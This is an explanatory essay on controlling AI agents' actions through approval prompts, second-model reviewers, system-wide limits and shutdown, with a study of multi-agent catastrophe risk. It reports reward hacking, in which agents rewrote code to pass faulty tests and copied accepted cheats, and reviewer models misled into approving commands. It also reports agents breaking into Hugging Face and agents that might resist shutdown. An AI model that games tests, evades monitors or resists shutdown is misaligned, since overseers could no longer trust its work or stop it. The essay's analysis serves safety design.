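Suppose one of the 200 month-end payments is harmful, and the manager can't tell which without examining it. If the manager examines a fraction *r* of the requests and approves the rest unread, the chance of stopping the harmful one is at most *r*. More fully:

chance of stopping it = s × r × d

Suppose a manager has 20 minutes to review 200 payments, one of which is harmful. With the best design in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers took about 33 seconds per decision and refused about 76% of harmful requests. At that speed, the manager could examine 36 of the payments, which gives an 18% chance of examining the harmful one. Multiplying this by the 76% chance of refusing it after examination gives about a 14% chance of stopping the harmful payment.

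Showing fewer requests raises *r*. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within set boundaries. That figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. A similar cut would leave the manager with 32 requests, few enough to examine in 20 minutes. The values of *s* in the table are invented for illustration.

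| Requests shown | Share examined (*r*) | Chance that the harmful one is shown (*s*) | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 18% | 100% | 14% |
| 32, chosen well | 100% | 90% | 68% |
| 5, chosen too strictly | 100% | 30% | 23% |

All three results are probably optimistic, because a manager who rarely meets a harmful payment will miss more of them than the volunteers did.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue, so the simulation shows only what would happen if real reviewers tired in the same way.

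An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately. In Turan's simulation, hiding a harmful action among 50 routine ones gave it a 40% chance of approval if the software escalated most routine actions. Limiting the number of approval prompts per run would help, but Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could test for one.

### Tying approval to content

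Even a careful approval is useless if the agent can change the action afterwards. European payment rules address this by requiring each confirmation code to be linked to an amount and a payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Someone who steals the code for a €1,840 payment to Harrow Print can't use it to pay anyone else.

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same rule to agents:

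1. A gateway on a separate computer turns the tool call into a standard record of its exact contents and calculates a hash of that record.
2. The gateway generates an approval card from the record. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, their phone signs a message tied to the hash.
4. The gateway runs the stored record, once only, before the approval expires.

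If the assistant swaps in a different account after the manager approves, the new request has a different hash, so the approval doesn't cover it. Many products lack this protection. In four of the eight runtimes where Kodathala and colleagues could measure it, the action could still be changed after approval and before it ran.

The 15 AI approvers caught 98% of attacks with the trusted card, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't show how many attacks a human reviewer would catch. The phone signs the hash without displaying it, so the user still depends on an accurate display. As with AP2's mandates, a valid signature doesn't show that the company owes the money.

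### Which actions deserve a prompt

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process in which software first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

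Reversibility, size and novelty are good criteria for the invoice assistant.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a reply as a draft | Allow | Staff can delete it. |
| Pay Harrow Print €1,840 against a matching order | Allow | The amount is small and the account is familiar. |
| Make a first payment to a new or changed account | Ask | The payment is hard to recover, and nobody has confirmed the account. |
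| Pay €8,000 in tax | Ask | The amount is large. |
| Delete the payment log | Ask | The company would lose its evidence. |
| Raise the assistant's own payment limit | Refuse | The job never requires it. |

Novelty matters because a forged "we have changed banks" email leads to a payment to a changed account, while a routine payment to a known account gives the manager little to judge. The size check should include the day's running total, to catch a large payment split into smaller ones.

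Making an action reversible can remove the need for an approval prompt, as delayed deletion does for databases. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends drafts, trial runs and staged execution where the task allows.

Reviewers may disagree about what is risky, which is another reason to write the criteria down. Turan had an AI model rate the same 125 actions in three different roles. The model rated 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role and only 45 in the "cautious" one.

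### A second model as the reviewer

AI developers increasingly use a second model to answer approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode sends risky tool calls to a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't justify its calls to the reviewing model, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach that model directly.

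*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the second model reviewed the other 720. It refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the second model, the user would have received 720 requests.

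False alarms are rare. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The rate of missed harmful actions varies much more. The table combines the two developers' results with an independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, whose figures come from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| System | Test material | Harmful actions missed |
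|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Scenarios with deliberately ambiguous permission, 128 in all | 81% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

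The 81% comes from unusually hard cases, and part of it reflects a gap in coverage. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the second model, and many of the risky changes were edits of this kind. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

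There is a strong case for using a second model for routine prompts. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and the human testers caught only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. However, this comparison is with tired or hurried reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

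A second model also lacks the outside knowledge that makes a person's approval valuable, such as whether the leaflets arrived. It can be fooled too. Trębacz and colleagues, who don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees, report that testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands.

The invoice company could let a second model refer a suspicious payment to the manager for approval even if the policy allows the payment without it, but not let the model approve a payment that the policy reserves for a person. If Harrow Print's account changes, the manager should phone the printer before approving the payment, using a number that didn't come from the email.

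## Many agents at once and the route to catastrophe

A manager can phone Harrow Print about one changed account, but nobody can check the actions of thousands of agents this way. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review every output when agents work in parallel and influence one another. Five factors can turn a small failure into a large one.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
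| Number | How many agents could make the same mistake | One assistant pays one false invoice, and 1,000 assistants pay 1,000. |
| Shared causes | How many of them rely on the same model, tool or policy | An update makes every assistant built on one model misread commas. |
| Speed | How much the agents do before a person can step in | At one payment a second, an assistant makes 600 payments in ten minutes. |
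| Delegation | How many agents a request passes through | A purchasing agent instructs a finance agent, which instructs a payment agent, and none of them checks the original claim. |
| Reach | How many people depend on what the agents can change | A mistake in a print shop delays some leaflets. A mistake at a power company can cut off a city. |

### One shared cause or a thousand separate ones

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an invoice assistant, and each assistant has a 0.1% chance per day of making a bad payment of €5,000. Together, the companies lose an average of €5,000 a day, whether the failures have separate causes or the same one. But a shared cause can make many assistants fail on the same day, and if all of them did, the companies would lose €5 million that day.

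| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad payment on a given day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more on the same day | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance of all 1,000 on the same day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

Failures are correlated when they happen together because they share a cause. If 1,000 assistants failed from separate causes, ten or more would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If every failure came from one shared cause, all 1,000 would fail together about once every three years and lose €5 million in a day. Even if only one failure in 100 came from the shared cause, all 1,000 would fail together about once in 274 years.

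A good safety record is weak evidence against a shared cause. In this example, the companies would have a 69% chance of going a whole year without a bad payment.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns, and nobody knows where. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together, but it found little evidence from deployed systems. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, has a similar concern about banks. It warned that reliance on a few providers and shared models could push them towards the same behaviour and worsen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

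Many agents acting at once can cause harm even if none of them makes a mistake. If prices fall and 500 funds' agents all sell, each sale may be sensible, but together they push prices down further. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

### A cascade of permitted calls

In a cascade, one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's trusted input. For example, Harrow Print could lose its business through a confusion of names:

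1. A credit agency's agent reads that Harrow Printing, a different firm, has gone bankrupt. It confuses the two names and lowers Harrow Print's credit rating.
2. Purchasing agents at 40 of Harrow Print's customers read the new rating and cancel their orders.
3. An agent at Harrow Print's bank reads the rating, notices the drop in orders and cuts the overdraft.
4. Harrow Print can't pay for its paper on time. The credit agency's agent records the late payment and lowers the rating again.

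Every agent had permission for what it did, and only the first made a mistake. The rating and the orders looked like separate evidence to the bank's agent, but both came from the same misread report. A check at the bank could reveal this only if both carried a record of their origins across company boundaries.

Correcting the rating might not stop the cascade either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on false information in its memory long after the original source is gone.

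Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many agents read each wrong output and how often they pass the error on. If *n* agents read it and each has a probability *p* of producing a wrong output as a result, one error leads on average to *R* = *n* × *p* more. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is:

1 / (1 − R)

With six readers and a 10% chance for each, *R* is 0.6 and the total is 2.5 errors. With a 20% chance, *R* is 1.2, so the number of new errors grows by a fifth at each step until few unaffected agents remain. The agents in the second case still stop 80% of the errors that reach them, so a company that tested them one at a time might think they were good enough.

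### Agents that copy cheating

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some counted again in each round. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

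| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same kind of network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The 94% figure comes from teams in which 33% of agents had already cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone's work. Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. A more controlled experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents could see. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments,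 and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show that deployed agents would copy a theft or a false payment. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results also don't show how often one would appear in real work. The habit faded in some settings. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, having seen an accepted cheat made little difference (39% cheated, compared with 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

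But the study does show that tests of single agents can miss how the same agents behave in a group. There is also some evidence of this outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation says the strength of this effect "is not yet clear", because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

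The "accepted" label is the most worrying detail for an authorization layer, because agents that can read the log of allowed actions may treat an entry there as approval of the method. An authorization layer's refusal is stronger than the "rejected" label in the experiments because it stops the action and would also stop identical copies. However, a check that misses the first harmful action will probably miss the copies too.

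### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software without AI has already shown how quickly permitted actions can add up. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its computers sent millions of unintended orders to stock markets in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what happened:

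1. Knight installed new code on the servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old program started.
3. The old program no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it went on sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.
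4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This activated the old program there as well.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The markets had no obvious reason to reject the system's orders, because they came from a broker with the right to trade. Knight checked for bad orders mostly before they reached the faulty system, and it did not compare the orders leaving that system with the orders entering it.

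Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

US law already required such a connection. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they would take a customer or the firm over a preset total limit. The controls must also look for duplicates and orders of the wrong size or price. Knight settled the case for $12 million, the first penalty under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule was sound, but Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned.

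### How such failures could become catastrophic

Knight's loss was a disaster for one firm. A catastrophe, as the word is used here, would leave a large population without essential services for months or kill many people. The argument that agents could cause one needs five premises:

1. Companies let agents act in services that millions of people depend on.
2. Many of those agents share a model, supplier or tool, so one flaw or attack can affect them all.
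3. The agents act faster than people can work out what is happening.
4. The failure spreads from one service to others.
5. People can't restore the services before the damage becomes severe and lasting.

In finance, the first three premises are at least partly true. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The FSB's warning about shared models supports the second premise, and Knight's losses support the third. For the fourth to hold, something worse than a fall in share prices would have to happen, such as a payment system failure that left employers unable to pay wages and shops unable to buy food.

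For electricity, the danger is easiest to see in small devices. Suppose agents from one company manage the charging of a million electric cars, and each charger draws 7 kilowatts. If the price of electricity drops at midnight and every agent starts charging at once, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so a jump that large could cause blackouts, even though each command to charge a car would be harmless by itself and permitted. A simple fix in this case is to have each charger wait a random part of an hour before starting.

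Cloud computing could connect failures in different sectors, because hospitals, banks and water companies may all rent computers from the same provider. Bengio and colleagues list cloud platforms, energy grids and financial systems among the critical environments where a loss of control would matter most.

Loss of control would also make the fifth premise more plausible, because the agents might resist people's attempts to stop them. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities that such a scenario requires.

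The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, reassessed the danger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present together in a real system. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

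### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

Backups protect essential services well against separate failures, but less well against failures with a shared cause. A country has many banks and power stations, so the failure of one rarely stops the rest. If two agents each miss 0.1% of bad payments independently, both will miss the same one in a million cases. If they share the flaw, the second agent won't catch what the first one misses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This will work much better if the agents use different models and can't see one another's votes. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat in Vaid's experiments is a small sign that different models can fail differently.

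People are also good at recovering from failures. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the wider market survived, and the main loss fell on Knight. Banks can reverse some payments, engineers can restart a grid, and staff can go back to paper for a while. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest, at least for accidents. Recovery is slower when people don't understand the failure, as when Knight's staff spread the fault to seven more servers. Recovery may also fail if companies have let go of the staff who knew how to run things by hand.

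The third objection is that companies are adopting agents slowly where it matters most. The Bank of England did not yet see firms using advanced AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole financial system, according to AllMind's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. But the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the risks will probably increase, "potentially rapidly". Slow adoption gives regulators time to learn from small failures, but it can end suddenly because a software supplier can switch on an agent for all its customers in a single update.

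The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. If everyone followed that advice, the first premise would be false and the argument would fail, but the agency and its partners observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Large financial losses and regional outages therefore seem plausible within a few years. A lasting catastrophe from permitted actions alone seems much less likely, because many separate attempts at recovery would have to fail.

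### Limits on all agents together

With many agents, the second of the four conditions is often the hardest to meet, because each harmful action looks normal by itself. Forty order cancellations within a minute of a single rating change are a clear warning, but a check can detect the pattern only if it counts cancellations across agents.

A system-wide limit caps the combined effect of all the agents. Suppose a company runs 200 invoice assistants, each allowed to pay up to €5,000 at a time. If they all fail together, they can lose €1 million in one round of payments. A shared cap of €100,000 would stop them after 20 full-size payments. Every copy of the check has to update the same record, as with one agent's daily total.

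No company can count the actions of other companies' agents, so the service that receives the requests should enforce some limits. The market access rule puts this duty on brokers because customers' orders reach the market through them. A bank could delay payments to new accounts if requests from one supplier's agents suddenly rose tenfold, and a grid operator could limit how many chargers start in the same minute.

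Financial regulators have been less strict about agents so far. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices covering governance, management of AI systems, cyber risk and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB has since finalised the practices. It "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards, whereas the market access rule requires brokers to have them.

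### Revocation and shutdown

Revoking an agent's authority is harder when the agent has delegated some of it, because its sub-agents may keep working credentials after the agent has lost its own. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. It also recommends that delegated permissions expire and that companies record who granted them, so that they can trace and revoke every permission that came from a compromised agent.

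Token expiry limits the damage even if nobody notices the problem. An agent that makes 60 calls a minute can make 86,400 with a token that lasts a day, but only 300 with one that lasts five minutes. But if the agent can renew the token automatically, the short life helps only when a person or a system blocks the renewal. The agencies therefore also recommend software that automatically reduces an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so waiting for people to meet would have added millions of dollars to its losses.

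Revoking an agent's authority doesn't erase what other agents have learned from it. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked better when they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A company should therefore also remove the bad example from shared records, although Vaid did not test whether this helps.

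Agents that notice a problem need a way to act on it. The technology site tbreak summarises a study of AI agents working together on mathematical proofs, in which one exploit helped clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs and warning others, but they had no way to stop the exploit. Letting any agent shut down the others would be dangerous, since an attacker could use that power too. A safer rule would let an agent pause a disputed result until a person or a separate program had checked it.

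Shutdown stops a whole group of agents at once. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its system when it behaved abnormally. But stopping everything can break the fourth condition, that a refusal does no harm. If 1,000 companies use the same authorization service and it goes down, a rule to refuse by default stops payments, including wages, at all of them. A mistaken policy update would do the same. In either case, the authorization layer would be the shared cause of the failure. The service's provider should release policy changes in stages, and companies should decide in advance which agents stop immediately, which finish their current task and which hand over to simpler controls.

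Companies also need to practise shutdowns, since these methods come mostly from finance and ordinary computer security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists stability among many agents and the ability to interrupt them among its ten principles for managing agents, but describes practice for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

Revocation, like any other check, doesn't stop an agent that has found someone else's key or copied itself to another company's server. The service that accepts the key has to cancel it, and whoever runs the server has to shut it down.
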